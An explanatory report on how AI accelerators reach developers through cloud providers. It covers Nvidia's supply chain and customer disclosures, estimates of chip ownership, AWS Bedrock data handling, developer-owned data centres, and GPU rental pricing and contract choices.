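# Cloud providers between chip makers and AI developers: access to compute, market concentration and regulation

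## How a chip reaches an application developer

Cloud computing is the rental of computing capacity over a network, usually billed by use. Amazon began renting out storage and servers through Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2006, and Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud followed. Customers at first rented ordinary processors, but the providers later added accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Demand for accelerators far exceeded supply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Computational Power and AI*, by Vipra and Myers West, describes the shortage in 2023, when a lender took GPUs as collateral and Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its own machines.

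Most companies that build or use AI still rent their compute (the computing capacity used to train or run AI models). Some rent from hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres at the largest scale, whether to rent them out or for their own services. Others rent from specialised clouds, or neoclouds, whose main business is renting accelerators. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025) includes CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius in this group. Customers include model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models, and application developers, which build products on models they did not train and may never learn which chips run those models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls the cloud's position between chip makers and these customers the intermediary role of compute providers.

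### From a design to a rack

An accelerator starts as a design. At this stage it exists only as intellectual property, usually owned by a company that has no factory. Nvidia and AMD design chips for sale. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia are custom accelerators, meaning chips designed by or for a cloud provider or AI company. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, a chip company that helps turn Google's architecture into a design a factory can make.

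Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the next steps for its own chips. Foundries, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) but also Samsung, turn the design into silicon wafers that each hold many copies of the chip. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The most important kind here is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data reaches the processor much faster than from ordinary memory. A packaging technique called CoWoS then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base so that they work as a single part. Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, assemble and test the final products.

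Several companies have worked on the chip by this stage, but it is Nvidia's product throughout, and Nvidia carries much of the risk of ordering too many or too few. It may place orders that it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure capacity ahead of its usual lead times. Few companies could replace these suppliers. In *Compute and Antitrust*, Belfield (2023) counted three that could make advanced chips and put the price of a new advanced factory at around $10 billion. At this stage, test results are the only evidence of what the chip does.

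The chip maker then sells the chip, often to a company other than the cloud provider that will run it. The company it invoices is its direct customer. Nvidia's direct customers include server builders, system integrators and distributors, so a server builder may buy the GPUs, mount them in racks and sell the racks to a cloud provider. The server builder owns the chips until it sells the racks, and Nvidia's invoice names the server builder, which complicates any count of who holds the chips. Nvidia may still know where the chips are going, because its engineers advise cloud providers on system designs before a purchase, whoever pays the invoice.

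A custom accelerator usually skips this step. Amazon has its Trainium chips manufactured for AWS and installs them in AWS data centres, so the same company designs, owns and operates them.

The buyer installs the racks in a data centre, which may belong to another company, and connects power, cooling and networking. It also adds its own control equipment. AWS, for instance, uses its own Nitro cards to handle networking in its servers. Once the racks are running, the operator can measure how much electricity they draw and how much data moves between them. The landlord, if there is one, needs to know only how much power and cooling its tenant requires.

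Nvidia's Rubin generation gives an idea of how quickly a new chip reaches cloud customers. Nvidia unveiled the platform in its fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026. In August, Nvidia (2026) said with its results that Vera Rubin, the system built around the new chip, was in full production. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman announced on 1 December that customers could rent Vera Rubin that day. The last two announcements came a little over three months apart, though production may have started some time before the August one.

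The provider still owns the chip while a customer rents it. The customer gets remote access, which means using the chip over a network without possessing it. When the rental ends, the provider can assign the same chip to someone else.

### Why a company stands in between

Cloud providers buy chips in bulk and rent them out in small amounts, so a start-up can use eight GPUs for a month without buying them. It could in principle buy them itself, but the market is organised around far larger orders. Nvidia typically delivers its data-centre products as whole racks, subsystems or modules, and Garman says AWS plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years. The chips also need data centres, and Belfield estimated that a new cloud region, a group of data centres that work together, costs about $10 billion.

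The cloud provider also starts building before customers know what they need. At the same AWS conference, Matt Wood, the company's chief AI and technology officer, said that AWS had cut the time from signing a lease to having a site ready from roughly 30 months to about 12. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026) reports that he credited smaller building units, more work in parallel, and doing about half of the electrical and mechanical work in factories while the building goes up. This is the company's own figure, and it counts from the lease, so finding land and a power connection may take additional time. Even with the shorter schedule, a developer who wants capacity next week needs a supplier that started at least a year ago.

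Pooling is the oldest argument for the cloud. Suppose one customer needs 100 accelerators by day and 20 at night, and another needs the reverse. If each buys enough for its own peak, they own 200 in total. A provider that serves both needs only 120, all of which are always in use. Brackett gives the familiar real examples of online shops, where demand peaks before the holidays, and office software, where it peaks during working hours. The argument is weaker for AI than for online shops because a long training run keeps its accelerators busy day and night for weeks, which leaves little slack for other customers. Pooling also can't fix a shortage that affects every customer at once, as in 2023, because too few chips have been made.

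The last reason is that running the machines takes work. Someone has to split a job into tasks, assign them to chips, notice when a chip fails and restart its task. Brackett points out that providers operating at global scale meet faults that a company with a few hundred servers has never seen. Vipra and Myers West add that much of the skill needed to get the most from scarce hardware is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and rarely write it down.

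These reasons matter more to some customers than to others. A model developer with steady demand for a very large number of chips can order them directly and gains little from pooling. It still lacks a finished building with power, and perhaps the staff to run it. The biggest customers therefore have quite different arrangements from the start-up with eight GPUs.

### Three routes to the same chip

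The first route is infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents computing capacity and runs its own software on it, including its own copy of a model. The second is a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, in which the cloud provider runs the model and charges for access by usage, so the customer does not manage any chips. The third is a dedicated site, which the customer owns or leases.

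| Route | Who owns the accelerator | Who runs the model | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service | The cloud provider, or a company that supplies it | The customer | Type and number of chips, hours, power, network traffic; ordinarily not the content |
| Managed model service | The cloud provider, or a company that supplies it | The cloud provider | Prompts and answers pass through its systems; what it keeps depends on the model and the settings |
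| Dedicated site | The customer or the lessor, depending on the contract | The customer | Nothing, if the customer owns and operates the site; otherwise whatever the contractor needs to run it |

Cloud providers learn how their rented hardware is used mostly from billing data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what compute providers already record for commercial purposes: hardware configuration, chip-hours, accelerator types, how GPUs are networked, power draw and bandwidth.

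*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats these records as the most readily available monitoring layer because they require no new infrastructure. They can show that a customer ran a thousand accelerators for a month, but not what the customer asked a model to do. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), a provider might need advances in confidential computing to inspect content on rented hardware. Confidential computing is a family of techniques that process data while hiding it from the machine's operator.

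On a managed model service, by contrast, the customer can be the one who lacks records. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies, says the usage data for calls to such a service are held in the hyperscaler's monitoring system. A company can usually draw on those logs. If its staff use the same model through a hosted chat product, the company often has little or no data beyond what it spent.

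An application developer can also buy model access directly from the model developer. The application developer then doesn't pay a cloud provider for that access, but one is usually still involved, because the model developer tends to rent its accelerators from a cloud provider.

Supply chains are longest at dedicated sites. Brackett recounts that Oracle contracted Crusoe to build capacity for OpenAI as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. OpenAI uses the capacity, Oracle supplies it to OpenAI, and Crusoe supplies Oracle. The contracts determine who owns the chips in such an arrangement, so ownership cannot be inferred from the name on the site.

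### One request, and who gets paid

Suppose a software company sells insurers a tool that summarises claims. The tool uses Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, which the company accesses through Bedrock. An insurer's employee pastes in a claim and requests a summary.

The tool sends the text and the model's name to Bedrock, which first checks whether the software company's settings allow the request. Under AWS's *Data retention*, as it stood in late November 2026, the project's setting comes first, then the account's setting for that region, then the model's default. Fable 5.2 requires a setting that lets AWS keep the text and have people review it. If the software company has chosen zero retention and has no exemption, Bedrock rejects the request with an error.

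If the settings allow it, the text goes to a copy of Claude that AWS runs. AWS keeps a separate account for each model provider in each region and, according to its *Data protection* documentation, copies the provider's software into that account after the provider delivers it. The Bedrock team owns and operates the account. Anthropic has no access to it, so it cannot see the logs or the customer's text.

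An accelerator then does the work in two stages. It reads the whole prompt and builds a working memory of it (prefill), then produces the answer piece by piece (decode). Decode depends heavily on how fast the chip can fetch the model's numbers from memory, which it must do again for each new piece. One type of chip can handle both stages, but AWS has also begun to split them between two. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) describes a system in which Trainium3 handles prefill and a new chip, Trainium3SR, handles decode using memory built into the chip, with no high-bandwidth memory. AWS offers this system as a limited preview, with its own model Ergo as the first example, so the insurer's claim would probably not pass through it yet. The software company would have little reason to notice either way, because it asked for a model without naming a chip.

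The answer goes back to the insurer. AWS may hold the prompt and the answer for up to 30 days.

The money takes a longer path than the text:

- The insurer pays the software company.
- The software company pays AWS for its use of the model.
- Anthropic receives its part under its contract with AWS.
- If the accelerator is an Nvidia GPU, AWS paid for it long before, perhaps through a server builder, which paid Nvidia, which paid TSMC, the memory makers and the assemblers.
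- If it is a Trainium chip, AWS paid its own manufacturing suppliers, and Nvidia earned nothing from the accelerator.
- The electricity supplier gets paid in both cases, and so does the landlord if AWS leases the building.

If the software company had chosen Ergo running on Trainium, neither Anthropic nor Nvidia would be on the list. AWS would design the accelerator, operate the data centre, and develop and sell the model.

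What each company can see changed during 2026, without requiring any change to the chips. When AWS put Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock in June, customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, subject to 30-day retention and human review. The security firm Securosis objected that customers had chosen Bedrock because the model provider never saw their data. It also found that AWS described the data as leaving its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote in a support article that the retained data stayed in the customer's AWS environment. By November, AWS had made the data-sharing setting a legacy option. AWS now carries out the review that Anthropic requires and shares no content with model providers.

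The retention rule also varies between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 can be used with zero retention, and AWS keeps none of its prompts or outputs for review, even where the customer's settings would allow it. All of this comes from what AWS has published about its own service, which outsiders have few ways to check. A buyer with confidential data should check the terms for the exact model, and check again when the model changes.

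### One company in several roles

AWS fills several roles between chip makers and application developers. It rents out Rubin systems and resells access to Claude through Bedrock. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, which develops Claude. AWS designs its own chips too, and expects servers with Trainium4, its next accelerator, to start entering production use in the second half of 2027. With Ergo, it competes against the model developers whose products it sells. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports that Ergo launched alongside a wider partnership that puts OpenAI's security models on Bedrock. Customers can call Ergo on Bedrock, adapt it with another AWS service, or run it on their own servers.

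It can make sense to combine these roles, because a provider that runs models learns what its next chip should do well, and a customer may like having one bill. But the provider also sets terms for companies it competes with. Anthropic, for example, needs AWS to offer Claude on decent terms while AWS promotes its own model. Nvidia also competes with some of its customers. Its annual report names Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft among its competitors because they design their own chips, and it counts all the major cloud providers among its customers.

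Nvidia has also moved into cloud computing. It has invested in Lambda and CoreWeave, which buy its chips, and it has its own cloud service, which runs on other providers' infrastructure, as Brackett notes. The hyperscalers rent from the specialised clouds. Microsoft accounted for more than half of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Google arranged to use CoreWeave's capacity to supply computing to OpenAI, which competes with Google in developing models.

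## Finding out who holds the chips

No public register lists the world's accelerators and their owners, so researchers have to work from company accounts, analysts' estimates and operators' announcements about their own sites. A chip maker's accounts show what it sold and whom it invoiced, while a cloud provider's accounts show what it spent on buildings and equipment, usually without separating out the accelerators. Neither shows who is currently using the chips, and the buyer, owner and user of a single GPU can easily be three different companies.

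### Nvidia's two groups of customers

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to *Methodology*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its estimates of who owns AI chips. In the quarter ended 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion, about 93% of its revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that $60.1 billion of these sales came from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from a group called AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise (ACIE). Libnanews (2026) gives the same split.

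Neither label covers only cloud providers. When Nvidia introduced them in May 2026, it defined hyperscale as the public clouds plus the world's largest consumer internet companies. ACIE covers the rest, so it combines specialised clouds with manufacturers, other businesses and governments that buy for themselves. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants to Decouple Its Reputation From Meta, Amazon, Google, and Microsoft* suggests that Nvidia separated the two groups to persuade investors that it does not depend on a few very large companies.

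If so, the next change had the opposite effect. In August, Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and recast the earlier quarters to match. The table compares the new sales series with the one from May, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter ended | Hyperscale, recast | ACIE, recast | ACIE share, recast | ACIE share, May version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
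| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% | 53% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% | 41% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 32% | 46% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% | 50% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% | – |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% | – |

Relabelling one company took 14 percentage points off ACIE's share for January 2026, so mixing the two series gives the wrong growth rate. The reported 195% rise in ACIE sales over the year to October 2026 uses the recast base of $16.1 billion. Using the $20.9 billion from the May version gives a rise of 128%, but that compares a group without the company to a group with it. Loose wording also causes trouble. The "about half" in the title of Estrada (2026), *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, refers to the July quarter, when the share was 45%.

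In the longer series, ACIE customers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales fell from more than half in early 2024 to under a third as hyperscalers' orders surged, and has since recovered most of that loss. Sales have shifted away from hyperscalers since late 2025, as Tunguz describes in *NVIDIA Q2 FY27 earnings*, but this follows an earlier shift towards them.

### Three customers who may not be owners

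The same accounts also show that three direct customers made up 14%, 11% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, Libnanews reports. The most common error is to assume that these customers are, say, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and to conclude that three companies now hold 36% of the new chips.

But Nvidia often sells to server builders. In its filing for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) also counts cloud providers and AI model makers among its direct customers, and both groups are also among its indirect customers, who buy through another company. The customer at 14% could be a server builder that supplies five cloud providers, or a cloud provider buying for itself. A hyperscaler that spreads its orders over several builders may not appear in the figures, even if it ends up with more GPUs than any customer listed.

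TechSpot's *Nearly 40% of Nvidia's revenue tied to two mystery customers, filing shows* reports that two direct customers accounted for 23% and 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Two indirect customers also contributed more than 10% each, but they bought mainly through the first two, so adding up all four shares would count many GPUs twice.

US accounting rules require a company to disclose only customers that make up at least 10% of its revenue, which can make comparisons over time misleading. OKdiario's *NVIDIA depende de un puñado de gigantes* (2026) compares the 44% of Nvidia's revenue that came from three customers in the first half of fiscal 2027 with the 35% that came from two customers a year earlier. The third-largest customer in the earlier period may have accounted for just under 10%, in which case the top three customers' share would hardly have changed.

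The same threshold explains most of an odd sequence in 2026. Three direct customers reportedly made up 54% of revenue in the quarter to April. In the July quarter Nvidia disclosed just one, at 16%. In October there were three again, with 36% between them. On a quick reading, two enormous buyers vanished for three months and came back. The half-year figures in the July filing show that they probably never left:

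- Over the six months to July, three direct customers made up 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue of $177.8 billion, or about $78 billion together.
- In the July quarter, one customer took 16% of $96.2 billion and every other customer took less than 10%. The three can't have bought more than about $35 billion between them.
- At least $43 billion of their purchases must then fall in the April quarter, for which Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) gives revenue of $81.6 billion. That is about 53%, which fits the reported 54% once rounding is taken into account.

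So two of the customers were most likely just below the disclosure threshold in July. Nvidia does not disclose whether the top three customers are the same companies each quarter, but if they are, their combined share fell from 54% to about 36% in one quarter and was still about 36% in October.

The drop looks real, but it may not mean that ownership became less concentrated. Nvidia reports sales by the location of the customer's headquarters. Subtracting one filing period from the other shows that sales to American direct customers fell from $63.8 billion in the April quarter to $60.1 billion in the July quarter, while sales to Taiwanese direct customers rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion. Hyperscale sales grew 13% in the same three months. Hyperscalers may therefore have bought more of their chips through server builders, many of the biggest of which are based in Taiwan.

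That is what we would expect if some large buyers had switched their orders to Taiwanese builders, but it doesn't prove they did, since Nvidia doesn't name its customers and one quarter is a short period. Such a switch would shrink a large direct customer's share without changing who owns the GPUs. A direct customer's location is also a poor guide to the end customer's. Nvidia estimates in its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

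Direct-customer figures are still good evidence of Nvidia's exposure to the companies it bills. OKdiario reports that three customers accounted for almost half of the money owed to Nvidia at the end of July, and five for around 70%. If a server builder ran into financial trouble, Nvidia could lose money even if the cloud providers buying its servers were financially sound.

### From sales to ownership

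Estimating ownership from sales requires tracing chips past the server builder and adding up several years of purchases. Epoch AI does this using analyst and industry research, company statements and financial disclosures. It assigns Nvidia chips to several hyperscalers and large cloud companies, but to only one leading model developer, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns. Much of the remainder falls under "Other", which is mostly Nvidia hardware that Epoch AI cannot comprehensively break down by owner. In its charts, "Other" also includes some smaller owners whose holdings it can estimate with confidence, such as Tesla. The category therefore does not measure the share held by specialised clouds.

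These estimates come closest to showing directly who owns the chips, but they are less independent of the other sources than they appear. If Epoch AI and a bank's analyst agree on how many GPUs Microsoft owns, both may have started from the same disclosure or industry report.

Estimating computing power from Nvidia's sales also introduces errors. Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking equipment, so dividing it by the price of a GPU gives too many GPUs. A plain count of GPUs is a misleading measure of compute because performance differs greatly between generations. Chips also appear in Nvidia's sales before they are in use. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says hyperscalers needed about a month to put its new Vera Rubin systems into production, half the time they needed for the previous generation. A buyer still waiting for a building or a power connection may take much longer.

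Nvidia's tables allow a rough estimate of one owner's purchases. The gap between the May series and the recast one should equal the purchases of the single company that Nvidia moved, and it adds up to $29.5 billion from early 2024 to April 2026. Benzinga (2026) notes that Nvidia has not identified the company, but Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm, believes it is SpaceX. He ties the move to SpaceX's plan to bring 8 gigawatts of computing capacity online next year, according to Channelchek's *Nvidia’s Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth*.

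The size of the gap supports him. SpaceX operates two very large data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which xAI set up to train its own models. Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* (2026) puts more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs in the first and more than 550,000 in the second. Spread over 770,000 GPUs, $29.5 billion comes to around $38,000 each, a believable price for recent hardware with its share of networking. The purchases also varied widely, from $0.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025 to $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026, as they would for a company filling one huge site at a time but probably not for a cloud with dozens of sites.

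Munster's estimate of how much SpaceX buys fits the tables less well. He estimates that the company accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter and roughly 3% in the quarter before. Three per cent of the April quarter's revenue is about $2.4 billion, but Nvidia reclassified $5.2 billion for that quarter. Either the 3% is too low, which seems likelier, or Nvidia reclassified some other company. The GPU counts are rough and date from a little after April, so the question remains open.

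Analysts also commonly estimate chip holdings from capital spending, though this method is cruder. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, raised its capital spending forecast for 2026 to between $125 billion and $145 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk’s New Role* (2026). To estimate the number of chips from this figure, an analyst needs to know what share is spent on accelerators. One possible share comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, who said in 2025 that Nvidia could capture about 70% of the cost of a $50 billion AI data centre, according to TechSpot.

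Applied to Meta's whole budget, that share would mean between $88 billion and $102 billion for Nvidia. Meta would then account for around half of Nvidia's hyperscale sales, which came to about $194 billion over the four quarters to October 2026. That is hard to believe, because the group also includes AWS, Microsoft and Google. Meta's budget also pays for land, buildings, ordinary servers and chips from other suppliers, and Huang's figure is a seller's estimate for a single kind of building. Capital spending can therefore give only an upper limit on the chips a company buys.

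Capital spending also misses rented capacity. When one cloud provider rents GPUs from another, the owner records the capital spending, and the tenant normally records its payments as operating costs. A hyperscaler that rents heavily therefore has more capacity than its capital spending suggests.

### Chips for rent and chips for own use

Nvidia's hyperscale group includes the big cloud providers and the largest consumer internet companies, such as Meta. Meta bought its accelerators to run its own services and train its own models, and a start-up can't rent GPUs from it as it can from AWS. The $60.1 billion of hyperscale sales in the October quarter therefore doesn't show how much reached the rental market, and Nvidia doesn't publish a split between internal use and rental. The big clouds also use accelerators for both purposes. Google, for example, needs them for its own models and for its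 cloud customers, and can move some of them from one use to the other.

Meta could start renting out its computing capacity. A presenter quoted by 24/7 Wall St. said that by June Meta was talking about possibly becoming a cloud business, and thought that selling compute would make its spending less risky. If Meta did this, the supply of accelerators for rent could rise suddenly, and the change would not show up in Nvidia's sales or in any estimate of who owns the chips. Anyone studying market power would then have to count Meta as a supplier, and anyone deciding which providers should check their customers would have another company to cover.

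This has already happened with SpaceX. In May, the market research firm IDC (2026) described SpaceX's agreement to sell capacity at Colossus to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI. Wccftech reports that Reflection, another AI developer, rents GPUs at Colossus 2, and that Google has contracted for capacity equivalent to 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with processors and memory. Google's capacity would equal about a seventh of the GPUs at Colossus and Colossus 2, if the figures are comparable.

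Google's contract shows that several companies can claim, with some justification, to have the same GPU. SpaceX bought and owns it. Google has the right to use it and might rent it to a Google Cloud customer, who might use it to offer a model to application developers. Who can use the GPU is what matters in a supply shortage. A lender will want to know who owns it, and a regulator who wants to stop a job needs to reach whoever controls the machine.

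ACIE also includes chips that hyperscalers use. CoreWeave's purchases belong there because it is a specialised cloud, but its main customer in 2024 was Microsoft, so a hyperscaler was using many of those chips. Hyperscalers are therefore paying for part of the apparent growth among other buyers.

### Is the cloud's position eroding?

AI developers still depend on cloud providers, though the hyperscalers have more competitors than they had two years ago and the largest developers have more ways to get compute without them. Most of the newcomers end up renting out compute themselves, and the few projects that bypass cloud providers are years from completion and depend on another party's credit.

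The hyperscalers have plenty of chips. Nvidia's sales to them rose 71% in the year to October 2026, and their share of its sales is below its late 2025 peak but higher than in early 2024. CIO Dive reports that Nvidia announced the deployment of 2 million additional GPUs at AWS in August, the plan that Garman later described to AWS customers.

It is harder to tell how many chips the specialised clouds hold. They get new hardware early. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) lists CoreWeave and Nebius with Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle among the providers already running Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises (ACIE) almost tripled in a year, but Libnanews points out that Nvidia does not divide that growth among the three groups, so nobody outside Nvidia can say how much of it came from the clouds.

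Some of the clouds' growth also depends on Nvidia. In the July quarter, Nvidia introduced agreements under which selected AI clouds buy its hardware and it promises to rent capacity from them, typically for six years. A cloud can withdraw that capacity and sell it to a customer willing to pay more. The promises give the clouds a minimum income, and they totaled $36 billion by the end of July. ACIE sales rose by about $8 billion in the same quarter, and some of that rise may be due to these agreements. If demand weakened, Nvidia could have to pay rent on chips it had sold.

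#### Custom accelerators

Custom accelerators hurt Nvidia more than they hurt the cloud providers. If AWS moves a customer's work from an Nvidia GPU to a Trainium chip, the work stays at AWS and Nvidia loses a sale. OKdiario lists this among the threats to Nvidia, whose large customers could also delay new data centres or keep old equipment for longer. Because these customers compete for the same technology and have similar expectations, several might do so at about the same time. Counts based on Nvidia's filings omit custom accelerators, so they understate how much compute Google and Amazon hold.

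Sales of Google's TPUs outside Google's own cloud are easy to miss, because they appear neither in Nvidia's accounts nor in the usual figures for cloud revenue. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of racks built around TPUs. Anthropic placed that order with Broadcom, although it could have rented the same kind of chip from Google Cloud. A developer that buys TPUs outright does not need Nvidia, and it needs Google more as a chip designer than as a cloud provider.

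JPMorgan has reportedly estimated that Nvidia's share of leading developers' future compute agreements has fallen to 39%. As described, the figure covers commitments, many of them for chips that haven't been made yet, so it can't be compared with Nvidia's share of current sales or installed chips. It also depends on whether agreements are measured in gigawatts, where TPUs count the same as Nvidia GPUs that draw the same power, or in dollars, where more expensive hardware counts for more. Because a handful of developers sign most of the largest agreements, one big TPU contract could move the share by several points. Without the bank's list of agreements and its unit of measurement, the 39% at most suggests that Nvidia's share is falling. That wouldn't show that cloud providers are losing power too, since a TPU agreement with Google Cloud would lower Nvidia's share while strengthening a hyperscaler.

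Not every large buyer is heading that way, either. In *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Is Going Exclusive With Nvidia for AI Compute*, Abdullahi sees SpaceX as accepting the risk of a single supplier to get as much computing power as it can now.

#### Developers with their own sites

xAI was the leading example of a developer that built for itself. It had the chips, the power and the staff, and within a few years its parent company was renting out large parts of both sites to competitors. That is one case, and Musk's companies are unusual. Still, it suggests why owning a site may not free a developer from the cloud business for long. A developer's need for compute rises and falls with its training runs, and idle GPUs lose value quickly. Renting them out is the obvious remedy, and a company that does so on this scale has become a cloud provider.

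In the Stargate arrangement with Oracle and Crusoe, a cloud provider stands between OpenAI and the data centre. In Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI will instead lease data centres directly from the site's developer, SB Energy. The lease covers about 4.25 gigawatts of computing load and runs for 20 years. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments, and the campus will use only Nvidia's hardware, with limited exceptions. The first of nine data centres should enter service in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028.

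This is the clearest sign of a developer becoming less dependent on cloud providers, but developers still lack the providers' financial standing. Nvidia writes in its July filing that AI clouds and model makers have plenty of demand but cannot secure long-term infrastructure contracts and investment-grade financing. It expects the large cloud providers to go on arranging land, power and buildings by themselves. OpenAI needs Nvidia as a guarantor for this site, and the guarantees end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. Part of the large cloud providers' advantage is therefore that landlords will readily lease them a building for 20 years.

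A cloud provider may still have a role under the Ohio leases. Nvidia's guarantees cover land, power and the building shell. The GPUs inside could belong to OpenAI, a cloud provider or a financing company, and their ownership can't be estimated until the contract for them is available.

#### Nvidia's approach to developers

Nvidia once seemed likely to challenge the cloud providers. Gardizy and Ma, in *Nvidia Restructures Cloud Team After Retreating From AWS Competition*, report that Huang had spoken of a service to rival AWS, but backed away and reorganised the cloud team a little more than two years later. Nvidia has since invested in other companies. Its shareholdings were about $35 billion in January 2026 and, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), $109.7 billion in October. Some of that increase comes from rising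 share prices, and the holdings extend well beyond clouds and model developers. Even so, Nvidia is helping to create buyers other than the hyperscalers, which is useful because its biggest customers design competing chips.

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, which Ekonomist lists among the quarter's highlights, fits the same pattern. Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download open models, which anyone can run on hardware of their choice. The purchase probably changes little about who holds accelerators, but it gives Nvidia a relationship with developers when they pick a model, often before they have picked a cloud. In the July filing, Nvidia warned investors that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers ran them mainly on competitors' platforms. Owning the site gives Nvidia a chance to make its hardware the easy choice, although most of those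 developers will still have to rent it.

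## Obtaining compute and working out its price

Cloud providers usually price accelerators by the hour, and the hourly price depends as much on the contract as on the chip. One example is the H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that providers still rent out in large numbers. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, quotes median on-demand H100 prices from CloudZero, which tracks cloud costs, and one-year contract prices from the research firm SemiAnalysis. TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026) gives AWS's rates for reserved blocks, and Digital Citizen reports a market rate from Silicon Data, which collects rental prices.

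| Contract for one H100 | Price per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|
| On demand, hyperscalers (median) | $7.89 | 2026 |
| AWS reserved block, US regions | $5.19 | From July 2026 |
| On demand, specialised clouds (median) | $4.17 | 2026 |
| Market rate (Silicon Data) | Close to $3 | August 2026 |
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | March 2026 |

The rows come from different surveys and months. Rents rose during the year, so a one-year contract signed in December would probably cost more than $2.35. But the gaps between contracts are far too wide for timing alone to explain.

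### Choosing a contract

Suppose a start-up wants to adapt an open model to legal documents and sell the result as a service. It needs eight GPUs for a few weeks of testing, then 64 for a three-week training run, and after that enough to serve customers all day.

The start-up can rent on demand for the testing, paying by the hour and stopping when it likes. The provider bears the risk that the chips sit idle between customers, which is one reason the price is high. Eight H100s cost about $33 an hour at the specialised clouds' median price. The start-up also pays for hours it rents but doesn't use, so if an engineer leaves the machines running idle over a three-day weekend, it pays about $2,400.

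The on-demand price can also change. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026) reports that Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October. AWS has promised not to raise its on-demand prices, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. This helps customers budget, but it also means AWS can't raise the on-demand price to ration scarce chips, so a customer may find none to rent.

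Interruptible capacity, which AWS calls spot instances, costs less because the provider can take the machine back. The provider earns something from chips that would otherwise sit idle. Customers usually protect a job by saving its state at intervals and resuming from the last saved point. If the provider interrupts a job four times a day, and each interruption loses half an hour of work and adds a quarter of an hour for restarting, the customer loses three hours in every 24. The interruptible price then has to be more than 12.5% below the on-demand price to save money. This assumes that a replacement machine is available immediately. In a shortage it may not be, and a three-week run could take twice as long.

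The training run needs all 64 GPUs at the same time, so the start-up may prefer to reserve them. AWS sells reservations, called Capacity Blocks, that last from one day to several weeks and can be booked up to eight weeks ahead. Customers pay the reservation fee when they book, at that day's rate, so later price increases don't affect them. However, if the training data isn't ready on the first morning, the start-up still pays for the idle GPUs. If the run extends into a fourth week, another customer may have the GPUs by then.

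AWS reviews these rates every quarter. It raised them by about 15% in January 2026 and by about 20% in July, so the price of an hour on one H200, the H100's successor, rose from $4.33 to $5.97. The start-up's run of 32,256 GPU-hours would have cost about $140,000 on H200s at the rate before the January increase and $193,000 at the July rate. A negotiated discount gives limited protection because large customers typically get a percentage off the list price, according to Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent*, so their bills rise with it.

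Published prices may also be per GPU or per server, which are easy to confuse. TradingPedia lists $14.24 an hour as AWS's on-demand price for an eight-GPU server of B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, but this is almost certainly the price of a single GPU. If it covered all eight, each would be $1.78 an hour, about a seventh of the $12.36 AWS charges to reserve one.

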